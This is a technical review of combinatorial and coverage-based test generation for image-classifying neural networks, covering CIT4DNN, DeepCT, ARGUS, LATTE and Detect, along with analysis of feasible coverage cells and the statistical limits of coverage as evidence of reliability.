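Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, turn Input Distribution Coverage into a test generator, CIT4DNN. Measuring coverage uses the VAE's encoder, while generating tests uses its decoder. The method has five steps:

1. Train a VAE and divide its informative latent variables into sections, as for measuring coverage.
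2. Choose a range of distances from the origin of the latent space.
3. Build a covering array containing every t-way combination of sections that is possible within that range.
4. Draw a random point from the sections given by each row. If its distance from the origin is outside the range, use a constraint solver to find a point in the same sections that is inside it.
5. Decode each point into an image.

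The distance from the origin controls how rare the inputs are. With nine independent standard normal variables, for example, most points lie about 3 from the origin, and very few lie beyond 6. A tester who wants unusual images can therefore choose points at distances that rarely occur.

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with two latent variables, each divided into four sections at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. They want rare inputs, at distances between about 2.90 and 3.26 from the origin, and only require every section of each variable to appear once (t = 1). The four boxes next to the origin are too close to it, so no row can use them. One row combines the second section of the first variable with the fourth section of the second. The random point for this row is too close to the origin, so the solver moves it to (−0.2, 3.0), at a distance of about 3.01.

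CIT4DNN's covering array for this example has six rows, and the paper states that six are required. If the sections are numbered from 1 to 4, the four rows (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be enough, because each section appears once for each variable and all four boxes reach the required distance. Like the integer program for road scenes, CIT4DNN builds its tests greedily and can return more tests than necessary.

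CIT4DNN builds a separate array for points unusually close to the origin because they are also rare. Their latent variables are all near average, so the decoded images may look bland rather than strange.

### How much does the covering array save?

The main experiments again use triples and 20 sections per variable. The MNIST model has nine informative variables, which gives 672,000 cells. One image hits 84 of them, and no test set with fewer than 8,000 images can hit them all. Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with drawing points at random from the latent space:

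| MNIST tests | Points generated | Triples covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs, CIT4DNN | 14,600 | 100% | 15 seconds |
| Common inputs, random | 100,000 | 100% | 137 seconds |
| Rare inputs, CIT4DNN | 16,100 | 100% | 74 seconds |
| Rare inputs, random | 1.5 billion | 88% | 1 hour (limit) |

Random sampling also finishes in a few minutes for common inputs, so the saving there is useful but not essential. The saving is very large for rare inputs, because only about one random point in 10,000 falls within the required range of distances.

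A covering array depends on the number of latent variables and sections, but not on what the images show. Testers can therefore build an array once and reuse it for any dataset whose VAE has the same number of informative variables. They can also shuffle the columns to get a new array, because every variable has the same sections and the order of the variables doesn't affect the distance from the origin. The times in the table may therefore not include building the array.

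CIT4DNN doesn't use the tested network's weights, so its images remain usable after retraining, whereas DeepCT has to run its linear programs again. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025) argue in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* that the computation required for black-box generation matters less because testers need new tests only when the underlying dataset changes.

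### Who supplies the correct answer?

A generated image has no human label. Each method therefore needs a substitute for one, known in software testing as an oracle:

| Method | Access to the network | Source of the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCT | all weights | the label of the seed image |
| Integer program and simulator | none | the settings of the simulated scene |
| CIT4DNN | outputs only | agreement between two networks |

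DeepCT relies on the new image being nearly identical to the seed. Ma and colleagues test changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Sun, Huang and Kroening describe this sort of oracle as a pragmatic compromise, because paying people to label every generated image would cost too much. They also say that there is no agreed best way to measure the distance between images, and that the oracle focuses on adversarial examples.

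This limits how useful DeepCT's coverage is as a test. Some cells may contain no image within 0.15 of any seed. A solver could still produce an image for such a cell, but the seed's label would no longer reliably give the correct output. The cell would count as covered even though nobody could tell whether the network had passed.

The simulator provides the most direct answer, because the tester placed the cars. It works only for conditions that the simulator can represent.

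CIT4DNN runs each image through two networks trained on the same data and reports a failure if they disagree. This needs no label, but it misses cases where both networks make the same mistake. Networks trained on the same images could easily make the same mistakes on inputs missing from that data, such as dim scenes, and a test of rare inputs should reveal these mistakes.

For networks that output an angle, Dola and colleagues count a failure only if the two outputs have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. If both networks steer to the right, the test passes however much their angles differ.

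### What if nobody could label the image?

A decoder produces an image for any point in its latent space, including points that no real image maps to. In a model of handwritten digits, a point between the 4s and the 9s may produce a shape that people can't agree on. Two networks may well disagree about it too, but that doesn't mean either is faulty.

Covering arrays make this problem more likely because they must include every combination within the allowed distances, even those that make no sense. A covering array for the Fashion-MNIST model in the previous section would include the nine sections that no image can reach, and would score 100% by construction. That score is based on the latent points, and some of the images generated from them could fall in different cells when encoded again.

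Dola and colleagues checked realism with several numerical measures and by looking at samples. They conclude that CIT4DNN's images are as realistic as any that the VAE can generate, but some of the VAEs were poor. One measure was the share of real test images with a generated image nearby, as judged by a separate image network. This share was 75% for the MNIST VAE, but only 27% for the one used for simulated driving images from Udacity.

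They also applied these measures only to common inputs, although rare inputs are the main reason for using CIT4DNN and are the most likely to look wrong. Dola and colleagues expect that going too far from the origin will produce images unlike the training data, and they leave finding the limit to future work.

### Staying close to a real image

Several generators from 2025 and 2026 search a latent space without trying to cover all combinations. ARGUS, by Duan and colleagues, starts from a real image and mixes in some of another image from a different class. If $z$ is the latent code of the original and $z'$ that of the other image, the new code is

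$$(1-\lambda)\,z+\lambda\,z'.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the result is 90% original. ARGUS then replaces the new code with the nearest entries in a learned list of codes before decoding it, which helps to keep the image realistic. Duan and colleagues measured how similar the images remained to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical, and how many different answers the variants of one image produced:

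| Network and images | λ | Similarity to the original | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.1 | 0.99 | 3.6 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.3 | 0.88 | 8.6 |
| ResNet50, 50 ImageNet classes | 0.1 | 0.90 | 18.2 |
| ResNet50, 50 ImageNet classes | 0.3 | 0.58 | 41.3 |

The images that produce the most varied wrong answers have also changed the most, so some of those answers may not be wrong. Duan and colleagues asked ten people to rate the generated images, and even those with $\lambda=0.3$ scored better than "good" on average. But the raters judged realism by comparing each image with the original, which doesn't test whether they could name the object without seeing the original. The rating study also left out ImageNet, the large photo collection where similarity fell furthest.

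In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) present LATTE, which takes a single step from each seed towards images of other classes. They contrast this with CIT4DNN's emphasis on covering combinations, and argue that a test should stay close in meaning to its seed, because otherwise a changed answer may reflect a changed image. They treat a changed prediction as a sign that the network's decision is unstable, not as a definite error. This is reasonable, particularly because LATTE deliberately moves towards regions where predictions become less certain, and a good classifier should be less certain about an 8 that has moved halfway towards a 9.

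*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that generates test images and tries to establish what has changed in them. Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator with 9,088 adjustable channels, many of which control a recognisable feature such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. It finds the channels that most affect the tested network's output and changes them one at a time. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then compares the images before and after each change.

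If the task is to detect glasses and only the eyebrows have changed, the original label still applies, so a large shift in output suggests that the network relies on an irrelevant feature. If the glasses themselves have changed, the vision-language model labels the new picture. Chen and colleagues compared several such models with the judgements of 69 people. Most models' new labels matched people's nearly as well as people's matched each other's, but deciding which changes were relevant was harder.

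Detect took about 6 seconds to find the influential channels when it used the network's gradients, and 140 seconds when it used only the outputs. The output-only method also found much weaker effects. The network's confidence score fell by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.58 for the better of the two gradient methods.

Changing one feature at a time makes a failure much easier to explain, but it loses the main advantage of combinatorial testing, which is finding failures caused by combinations of features. If a network overlooks glasses only when the light is dim and the head is turned, Detect can find the failure only if the starting image already has dim light or a turned head.

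## Can full coverage be reached, and what would it leave untested?

DeepCT's generator works through every on/off cell in a layer, but it did not reach full coverage of either network Ma and colleagues tested. In the smaller network, it covered 98.23% of the pair cells, averaged over 50 seed images, leaving about 320 of the 18,112 cells uncovered. The other scores imply that about 5.7% of neuron pairs had one uncovered cell and about 0.7% had two.

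There may be no image that can hit those cells, or the generator may have missed one. Each of its linear programs fixes the activation patterns of earlier layers, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that no such image exists.

### Cells that no input can hit

For the toy network from the earlier sections, one can settle it by hand. The three neurons in its first layer compute $4x_1+x_2$, $-2x_2$ and $-x_1+x_2$, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The middle neuron never turns on. The third turns on only if $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, and then the first neuron's sum is positive too. The first neuron is off only when both inputs are zero. This leaves three possible patterns, 000, 100 and 101, and the following pair cells:

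| Neurons | Cells that some input hits | Cells that no input hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 00, 10 | 01, 11 |
| 1 and 3 | 00, 10, 11 | 01 |
| 2 and 3 | 00, 01 | 10, 11 |

Only seven of the twelve cells are feasible, so no test set can score above 58.3%. The two inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0.5) scored only 41.7% earlier, but they hit five of the seven feasible cells. The other two require the input (0, 0) exactly, so a tester who drew inputs at random would practically never hit them.

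Ma and colleagues' example could have a similar limit. Neurons 3 and 4 matched neurons 1 and 2 in all four tests, and if they matched for every possible input, no test set could score above 83.3%.

Copying neurons can lower coverage without changing a network's output. For example, if a layer has two neurons and the tests hit all four cells, its coverage is 100%. We can add a copy of each neuron with the same incoming weights, then halve the outgoing weights of the originals and the copies. The next layer receives the same sums as before, so the network gives the same output for every input, but the same tests now reach only 83.3% coverage.

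Copying neurons can also raise or lower the score without changing the tests or the network's behaviour. Suppose a layer has two neurons that take all four combinations of states and two that never change. The tests cover 13 of 24 pair cells, or 54.2%. Copying the two changing neurons raises coverage to 37 of 60 cells, or 61.7%, while copying the two constant ones lowers it to 26 of 60, or 43.3%.

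Exact copies are probably rare in trained networks, but weaker dependence can also make full coverage impossible. If one neuron turns on only when another does, one of the pair's four on/off combinations never occurs. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, call two on/off properties "qualitatively independent" when all four combinations occur, so that knowing one never determines the other. Full pair coverage requires every pair of neurons in the layer to be qualitatively independent. Ordinary training for accuracy doesn't aim at this, and it isn't obvious why a developer would want it.

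### How few tests would free factors need?

One might blame a low score on the huge number of cells, but for pairs this is mostly wrong. If testers could set every neuron directly, a handful of tests would be enough. Around 1970, Katona, Kleitman and Spencer, and several others worked out the exact number. According to Lawrence and colleagues, n tests can cover all pairs of at most

$$\binom{n-1}{\lceil n/2\rceil}$$

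on/off factors, where $\lceil n/2\rceil$ is half of n, rounded up. For n = 12 this is $\binom{11}{6}=462$. Twelve tests therefore cover every pair of up to 462 factors, which is 425,964 cells.

The construction is short enough to check:

1. In the first test, turn every factor off.
2. For each factor, choose six of the remaining eleven tests in which to turn it on. Give every factor a different choice.

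Any two factors are both off in the first test. Each is on in six of the other eleven tests, so at least one test has both on. The two sets of six tests are different but equal in size, so each factor is also on in some test where the other is off, and the pair takes all four on/off combinations. With n = 4, the same construction gives the four tests for three switches. Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, document a function that builds these arrays in SageMath, an open-source mathematics system.

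Free factors don't even need a clever design. If each of k factors is on or off with equal probability, independently of the rest, the chance that n random tests miss at least one pair cell is at most

$$4\binom{k}{2}\left(\frac34\right)^n.$$

For 512 factors, 62 random tests bring this below 1%. For 255 factors, 40 random tests would miss between one and two of the 129,540 cells on average. The 40 tunnel images mentioned earlier covered only 25.39% of a layer that size.

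A shortfall like that comes from how the images change the neurons' activations. Some neurons change together, and others hardly change at all. Neurons that hardly change can cause a serious shortfall even when they are independent. If two independent neurons are each off for 1% of inputs, both are off for only one input in 10,000. The similarity of the images also matters, and a score alone can't distinguish these causes from infeasible cells.

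### Deciding which cells are feasible

When measuring coverage of operating conditions, Cheng and colleagues use the engineers' constraints to exclude impossible cells from the denominator. Neither their later neuron k-activation metric nor DeepCT's dense coverage makes this correction. Nobody has written rules for which neurons can be active together, so a tester would have to work them out from the weights.

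In the first hidden layer, each neuron's sum is a linear function of the pixels, so one linear program can determine whether any pixel values hit a given cell. Checking a layer of 64 neurons takes at most 8,064 such programs, and most cells won't need one because some test will already have hit them.

Deeper layers are harder because an input can reach them through many different activation patterns. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* likens these patterns to the execution paths of a program, and describes covering them all as intractable for networks of practical size. A first layer of 64 neurons has up to $2^{64}$ patterns, too many to solve a separate linear program for each. A solver can instead treat every neuron's on/off state as an unknown and search over the patterns, ruling out many at a time. Formal verification tools, which try to prove that a network can never behave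 in some forbidden way, solve the same kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2018 that exact methods suffered from combinatorial explosion. Marijan and Gotlieb class the complexity of Reluplex, a well-known exact tool, as NP-complete and say it only handles small networks.

A cell counts as feasible only if a valid input can hit it, but even a perfect solver could determine only whether some array of pixel values hits it. That array might look like static, and no formula defines which arrays are valid photographs. In *The Good and the Bad*, Gannamaneni, Akila and colleagues (2022) show that the restriction to valid inputs matters for single-neuron coverage. They find an upper bound on the neuron coverage that test data can achieve when the data come from the operational design domain instead of the entire input space.

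A solver can therefore rule cells out but can't confirm that they are feasible. If tests hit 6,000 of a layer's 8,064 pair cells and a solver proves that 500 others are impossible, then between 6,000 and 7,564 cells are feasible, and the tests have covered between 79.3% and 100% of them. This range is wide but more informative than the raw score of 74.4%.

### What can go wrong after full coverage?

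Even if every cell is feasible and the tests cover them all, the tests can still miss a fault. For example, with three on/off switches, the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every combination of settings for each pair of switches, but they miss a fault that appears only at 111. The tests 111, 100, 010 and 001 have the same 100% pair coverage and catch it.

A single neuron can create such a fault. Suppose three neurons each output 1 when on and 0 when off, and a neuron in the next layer adds up their outputs and subtracts 2.5. The result is −0.5 with two of them on and 0.5 with all three on, so the next neuron turns on only when all three are on. If its output then causes a wrong answer, the failure needs all three neurons on. Covering triples would catch it, but a neuron that adds up ten such outputs and subtracts 9.5 would create a failure that needs all ten on.

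Increasing t does not help with a different kind of miss, because inputs with identical on/off states can receive different answers. Suppose that the toy network ended after its second layer, and the three sums there were scores for classes A, B and C, with the highest score deciding the answer. For every input with the first-layer pattern 101, these scores are

$$7x_1+3x_2,\qquad 17x_1-2x_2,\qquad -13x_1+8x_2.$$

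The following three inputs all have that pattern:

| Input | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 | −2 | 8 | C |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | A |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 5.3 | 7.3 | −1.7 | B |

When the state of every hidden ReLU neuron is fixed, each class's score is an affine function of the inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant), but which class has the highest score can still vary with the input. After the test (0, 1), the other two inputs add nothing to hidden-layer coverage for any t, even though the network could classify one of the three inputs correctly and the others incorrectly.

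Pair cells are much coarser than complete patterns, and they also ignore how strongly a neuron responds. In the real second layer of the toy network, the middle neuron outputs about 0.01 for one of the earlier inputs and 13.5 for another, and both count as on. DeepGauge's finer sections reduce this problem, but one test is enough to cover a section whether it contains most of a neuron's outputs or hardly any. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that coverage should account for how densely the outputs fall in different parts of the neuron's range.

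Coverage of operating conditions has the same weakness. In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng and colleagues describe a network that recognises German traffic signs. Its confidence about an "end of no overtaking zone" sign fell from 100% to 16.6% when they added random noise to the image. The noise doesn't change the weather, the time of day or the road, so both images belong in the same cell. In their work on projection coverage, they propose using it to make sure that the important scenarios are present, and leaving robustness within each scenario to formal verification or adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images.

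### Do failures depend on only a few neurons?

Testing pairs or triples makes sense if few failures depend on larger combinations. Failure records for ordinary software support that assumption, and Ma and colleagues say that similar conclusions "might also be applied" to neural networks. But they tested only pairs and left the effect of the combination size, t, on finding defects to future work.

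In their paper on dependability metrics, Cheng and colleagues expect neurons near the output to detect high-level features, and the best case for the idea depends on this. If one neuron responded to pedestrians and another to dim light, a failure to recognise pedestrians in dim light would involve just two neurons. Covering pairs would then require a test with pedestrians in dim light, even if nobody had thought to label images by brightness.

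However, the same paper warns that a single neuron's activation usually has no strong connection to the network's result. A feature may instead correspond to a pattern across many neurons. Suppose dim light shows up as ten particular neurons being on together, and each of them is also on in many bright scenes. Tests can then cover every pair of the ten using only bright images. To cover the full combination deliberately, testers would need to cover ten-way cells, and a layer of 64 neurons has about 155 trillion of those. Twelve tests can hit at most 12 of the 1,024 cells for any one group of ten.

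The NIST handbook's explanation for the software rule, that programs branch on few variables, does not apply to neural networks either. A neuron in a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. In Ma and colleagues' smaller network, every neuron in the second hidden layer has 64 inputs. Many of the weights may be too small to matter, but no programmer limited the number of inputs to keep the logic readable.

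Neurons also have no specification. An engineer who tests flow volume below 2.2 litres per minute knows what the software should do, but nobody can say whether a particular neuron should be on for a particular photograph. Cheng and colleagues note that developers can only study a neuron's meaning after training, for example with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Retraining may change what the neuron responds to.

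Combinatorial testing also assumes that every test containing the faulty combination fails. Otherwise, one test per cell is not enough. The assumption is reasonable for a program that crashes whenever two settings occur together, but a neural network's answer also depends on the strength of the two neurons' outputs and the state of all the other neurons. If 5% of the inputs in a cell fail, one random input from that cell has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, and 59 random inputs are needed for a 95% chance. The weights in scenario projection coverage allow for this by requiring several data points per cell, but neither neuron criterion has an equivalent.

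Another objection to DeepCT's use of pairs, from Marijan and Gotlieb, is that real systems typically have much higher levels of interaction. As a claim about failures in ordinary software, this fits badly with the NIST group's records, in which no failure needed more than six conditions. It could well be true of neurons, but neither Marijan and Gotlieb nor Ma and colleagues count how many neurons a misprediction needs, so they have no data comparable to the table of software failures. The rule that failures need only a few factors seems more likely to hold for operating conditions, which are more like the factors in that table.

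### Coverage does not give a failure rate

In Cheng and colleagues' car-detection example, eleven images covered all 69 feasible pair cells. Even if the detector got all eleven right, we could not tell from that how often it would fail on the road.

If the eleven images were a random sample of the driving the car will do, there would be a simple answer. A detector with failure rate p passes n independent random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

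$$p \le 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For n = 11 the bound is 23.8%. Eleven perfect results would therefore be consistent with a detector that fails on almost a quarter of all images. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 random tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

Even the 24% bound doesn't apply to the actual images, because they weren't a random sample. An integer program chose the added scenes to differ from those already in the set. If the images hit every cell, a detector could still pass them all and fail on half of ordinary daytime traffic, and one can't calculate how unlikely that is without knowing how the chosen scenes relate to the rest.

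Cheng and colleagues can fairly reply that coverage has a different purpose, which is to make data collection diverse. In nn-dependability-kit, they claim only "a relative form of completeness" and contrast coverage with driving as many kilometres as possible, which may record the same few situations repeatedly. Random testing does have this weakness. If rainy nights make up one in 1,000 of the images a car sees, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none, whereas a set with full pair coverage always contains one.

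In their safety argument, coverage is also only one piece of evidence. It supports the claim that the collected data cover the operating scenarios, while accuracy measurements, tests with distorted images and formal verification support other claims about the network. Once the network is in use, a monitor compares its activation patterns with those from training and warns if a pattern is new. Dividing the evidence this way is sensible, and it means that full coverage alone was never intended to show that a network is safe.

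The dependability paper is less convincing when it combines coverage with a failure statistic. It suggests that engineers could discount a measure such as the mean time between failures according to scenario coverage, so that 1,000 hours with 56.1% coverage would become 561 hours. But the missing scenarios might be harmless, or the system might fail in them every time, and the share of missing cells doesn't show which. It also ignores how often each scenario occurs.

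Their other suggestion, to analyse performance in each scenario separately, is much better. If testers sample at random within each scenario and know how common each one is, they can calculate the overall failure rate. For example, if 10% of driving happens at night, and the failure rate is 1% by day and 20% at night, the overall rate is 2.9%. The scenarios must not overlap, which rules out pair cells, since every photograph belongs to several. This method also needs far more data than coverage does. Bounding the failure rate at 1% in each of the 72 motorway scenarios would take 299 random tests per scenario without a failure, or 21,528 in total, whereas nine well-chosen scenes cover all the pairs.

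## Do tests built to raise coverage find more failures?

Coverage might be a good target for a test generator, even though nobody can turn a coverage score into a failure rate. A generator that targets combinations not yet covered may find failures it would otherwise miss. Ma and colleagues looked for this effect when they evaluated DeepCT.

### DeepCT against random noise

Ma and colleagues used two small networks that classify MNIST digits. One has three hidden layers and 97.63% accuracy, and the other has five hidden layers and 97.51% accuracy. They picked 1,000 test images that the networks classified correctly. For each image they made 10,000 random variations, changing every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.15, the same limit they set for DeepCT. A variation counts as a failure if the network labels it differently from the original.

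Random noise caused at least one failure for 194 images on the smaller network and 178 on the larger one, a total of 266 different images. Ma and colleagues excluded those 266 and ran DeepCT on 50 of the remaining 734. The table gives their averages per image, with coverage of neuron pairs measured over all hidden layers. The last column is a rough calculation from their running totals.

| Hidden layers | Tests | Tests so far | Sparse coverage | Dense coverage | Failures among tests so far | Failures among new tests |
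|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Random noise | 10,000 | 2.28% | 34.95% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | DeepCT, layer 1 | 4,073 | 60.27% | 81.56% | 0.29% | 0.3% |
| 3 | DeepCT, layer 2 | 6,768 | 76.94% | 91.98% | 2.17% | 5% |
| 3 | DeepCT, layer 3 | 8,032 | 93.62% | 98.23% | 9.91% | 51% |
| 5 | Random noise | 10,000 | 1.18% | 32.56% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | DeepCT, layer 1 | 8,547 | 46.96% | 75.10% | 1.87% | 2% |
| 5 | DeepCT, layer 2 | 11,573 | 68.91% | 87.52% | 3.53% | 8% |
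| 5 | DeepCT, layer 3 | 13,129 | 97.15% | 99.05% | 8.84% | 48% |
| 5 | DeepCT, layer 4 | 13,217 | 97.41% | 99.11% | 9.35% | 85% |
| 5 | DeepCT, layer 5 | 13,351 | 97.81% | 99.21% | 9.98% | 72% |

The dense scores make the random tests look more thorough than they were, because a single image already scores 25%. The 10,000 variations added only about 10 percentage points in the smaller network and 8 in the larger. Ma and colleagues also report that the random tests hit at least two cells for only 33.75% of neuron pairs in the smaller network, so in the other two thirds of pairs, neither neuron ever changed state. If the neurons that stayed constant were spread evenly over the layers, they made up about four in five of the hidden neurons.

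DeepCT found failures for all 50 images on both networks, so it can find adversarial examples where a large amount of random noise produces none. This result does not show whether the advantage comes from covering more combinations.

### What the comparison leaves open

Random noise scored 0% because Ma and colleagues kept only images on which it had already found no failures. They explain that noise often produces many adversarial examples for a fragile image, and that including such images would make the overall failure rate look too high. This is a fair reason if the question is whether DeepCT can add anything to random testing. But the table can't show how much better DeepCT is than random noise on ordinary images, where random noise found failures for almost a fifth of the images.

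The two kinds of test also change the image in very different ways. Noise is weak because its effects mostly cancel out. Suppose that a neuron in the first layer has one incoming weight for each of the 784 pixels, and that all the weights have the same size $w$ but various signs. If every pixel changes by an independent random amount between −0.15 and 0.15, the standard deviation of the change in the neuron's sum is

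$$0.15\,w\sqrt{784/3}\approx 2.4\,w.$$

If every pixel instead changes by 0.15 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by $0.15\times784\,w\approx118\,w$, almost 50 times as much. (This ignores that a black pixel can't get darker.) DeepCT's linear program sets the direction of each pixel's change, so it can produce such coordinated changes.

Coordinated changes turn more neurons on and off than noise does, and they can also move the scores for the ten digits much further. They would therefore tend to raise both coverage and the number of failures even if coverage had no effect on failures. Ma and colleagues didn't include a gradient-based attack, which would have been a much more informative comparison than noise because it also coordinates its changes but doesn't use coverage. They also compare numbers of tests rather than computing time, although solving a linear program takes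 far longer than adding noise to an image.

In the smaller network, the first 4,073 tests brought dense coverage to 81.56% and produced about 12 failures per image. The last 1,264 tests added about six points of coverage but produced about 650 failures. Ma and colleagues note that the failure rate jumps at some layers, and suggest that some layers may need more intensive testing.

This could mean that the failures are concentrated in the last few cells, which would support the case for coverage. But those cells may simply require larger changes to the image, and a heavily changed image is more likely to fool the network whichever cell it hits. Ma and colleagues don't report how large the changes were at each stage, so their results fit both explanations. To tell them apart, one could run the same solver with cells chosen regardless of whether a test had already hit them, and compare images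 with changes of equal size.

Even 800 failures per image may include very little variety, because all of them are slightly altered copies of one digit and could share a single cause.

### CIT4DNN: more failures at the same coverage

CIT4DNN builds covering arrays in the latent space of a VAE and, unlike DeepCT, does not depend on seed images. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) tested it on five image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), runway images for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) and simulated driving (Udacity). They call a disagreement between two networks a "fault", but in this report's terms it is only a possible misprediction.

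Common inputs in the table come from the 99% of the latent distribution with the most typical distances from the origin. Rare inputs come from a region with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Images | Disagreements, common inputs | Disagreements, rare inputs | Most that real test images could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) | 2.4% |
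| Fashion-MNIST | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) | 14.2% |
| SVHN | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) | 8.3% |
| TaxiNet | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) | |
| Udacity | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) | |

The last column follows from the networks' accuracy. Two networks can give different answers only if at least one is wrong. The MNIST networks misclassify 0.95% and 1.47% of the real test images, so their answers can differ on at most 2.42% of them.

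Dola and colleagues conclude that failures become denser as inputs become rarer. This is true of four collections but not of Udacity. Coverage can't account for the difference between the two columns, because the tests in both cover 100% of the feasible triples of latent sections.

In a separate experiment with MNIST, Dola and colleagues found 671 disagreements using one covering array. They then added a second array, made by shuffling the columns of the first, and the total rose to 1,339. The second array couldn't add any coverage, because the first had already reached 100%, but it nearly doubled the number of failures. The researchers report that the number of failures found grows linearly with the number of arrays. At least beyond full coverage, the number of tests seems to matter much more than the coverage score.

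Generated images also cause far more disagreements than real ones, even when the generated images are supposed to be common. For MNIST and SVHN, the share of generated images that cause disagreements is more than twice the maximum for real test images. The covering array may expose weaknesses that the real test images miss, or the VAE may generate digits and clothes that nobody could classify with confidence.

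To measure how much the covering array contributes, one could draw random points from the same VAE, decode the same number of images and count the disagreements. Dola and colleagues compared random sampling with CIT4DNN on coverage and time, but not on failures. For common inputs, I expect the failure rates to be similar. The sections all have equal probability, and a covering array should use each about equally often, so its images should look much like a random sample. Dola and colleagues did find that the two kinds of sample scored about the same for realism. For rare inputs, CIT4DNN has a clear practical advantage because it can produce them with little computation.

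### CIT4DNN against other generators

Dola and colleagues counted failures when they compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, another test generator that searches the latent space of a VAE. They used the three datasets with class labels and stopped each run at full coverage or after five hours. SINVAD reached the five-hour limit in every run, while CIT4DNN reached full coverage in less than 15 minutes.

For common inputs, one covering array found more failures than SINVAD on two of the three collections. On MNIST, SINVAD found 842 and CIT4DNN found 671. CIT4DNN overtook it with the second array, which brought the total generation time to only 50 seconds. So CIT4DNN is much more efficient, but the MNIST result is also an example of a test set with lower coverage finding more failures. (The results section reports a fivefold advantage in coverage for common inputs. The introduction claims nine times more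 coverage and 6.5 times more faults, without explaining the difference.)

For moderately rare inputs, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many failures as SINVAD. CIT4DNN is designed to place every test in that region, so the result is strong evidence about its speed and targeting but much weaker evidence that covering triples is a good way to choose among rare inputs. Testing that would require a comparison with rare inputs chosen in other ways.

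Dola and colleagues also measured diversity, using human-chosen features of handwritten digits: brightness, number of pen movements and orientation. For each pair of features, they made a grid and measured how many cells the tests filled and how widely the filled cells were spread. They compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a generator designed to explore these features. DeepHyperion-CS ran for an hour and CIT4DNN for less than two minutes. CIT4DNN's common and rare inputs together scored better on both measures, and the difference was statistically significant.

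This is good evidence that covering combinations in a latent space can produce varied images without anyone naming the features first. A more varied test set may well find more distinct faults, but Dola and colleagues don't group the failures by cause, so their experiment doesn't test that.

They also report that diversity rises with t, the number of latent variables in each combination. But the test sets also grow with t, which confounds the comparison. Covering every section individually takes at least 20 tests, covering pairs takes 528 to 832 depending on the collection, and covering triples of MNIST variables takes about 14,600. A set of 14,600 images would fill more cells than a set of 20 even if every image were random. Comparing equal numbers of tests for each t would show whether larger combinations themselves increase diversity.

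### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

The best-known negative results concern single-neuron coverage, so they apply to combinations of neurons only by analogy. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that raises neuron coverage. This partly avoids the problem with the DeepCT comparison, because the high- and low-coverage tests come from the same basic attack.

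An ordinary attack looks for a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the network give a wrong answer. With the added term, one of the two attacks minimises

$$c\,L(x+\delta)+\lVert\delta\rVert+\lambda\sum_{l}D(a_l,U).$$

$L$ is a loss that encourages a wrong answer, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ measures the size of the change, and the constant $c$ balances these two terms. The last term, which is new, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the neurons' outputs $a_l$ in each layer $l$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, where all outputs are equal. In a layer of four neurons, this penalty is zero if all four respond equally and about 1.39 if only one responds. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the attack harder to activate inactive neurons.

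Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They used eight networks: four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two for steering a car. Besides the failure rate, they measured two other things that a tester might care about. One was naturalness, which they scored with two automatic measures of image quality. The other was the balance of the network's answers, for which they used Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology:

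$$J=\frac{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln C}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $C$ is the number of classes. For a digit classifier, $J$ is 1 if it assigns the same number of images to each of the ten digits, and 0.30 if it assigns half the images to 3 and half to 8.

For each property they looked at 64 correlations with neuron coverage. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7 in size.

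| Property of the tests | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of the answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

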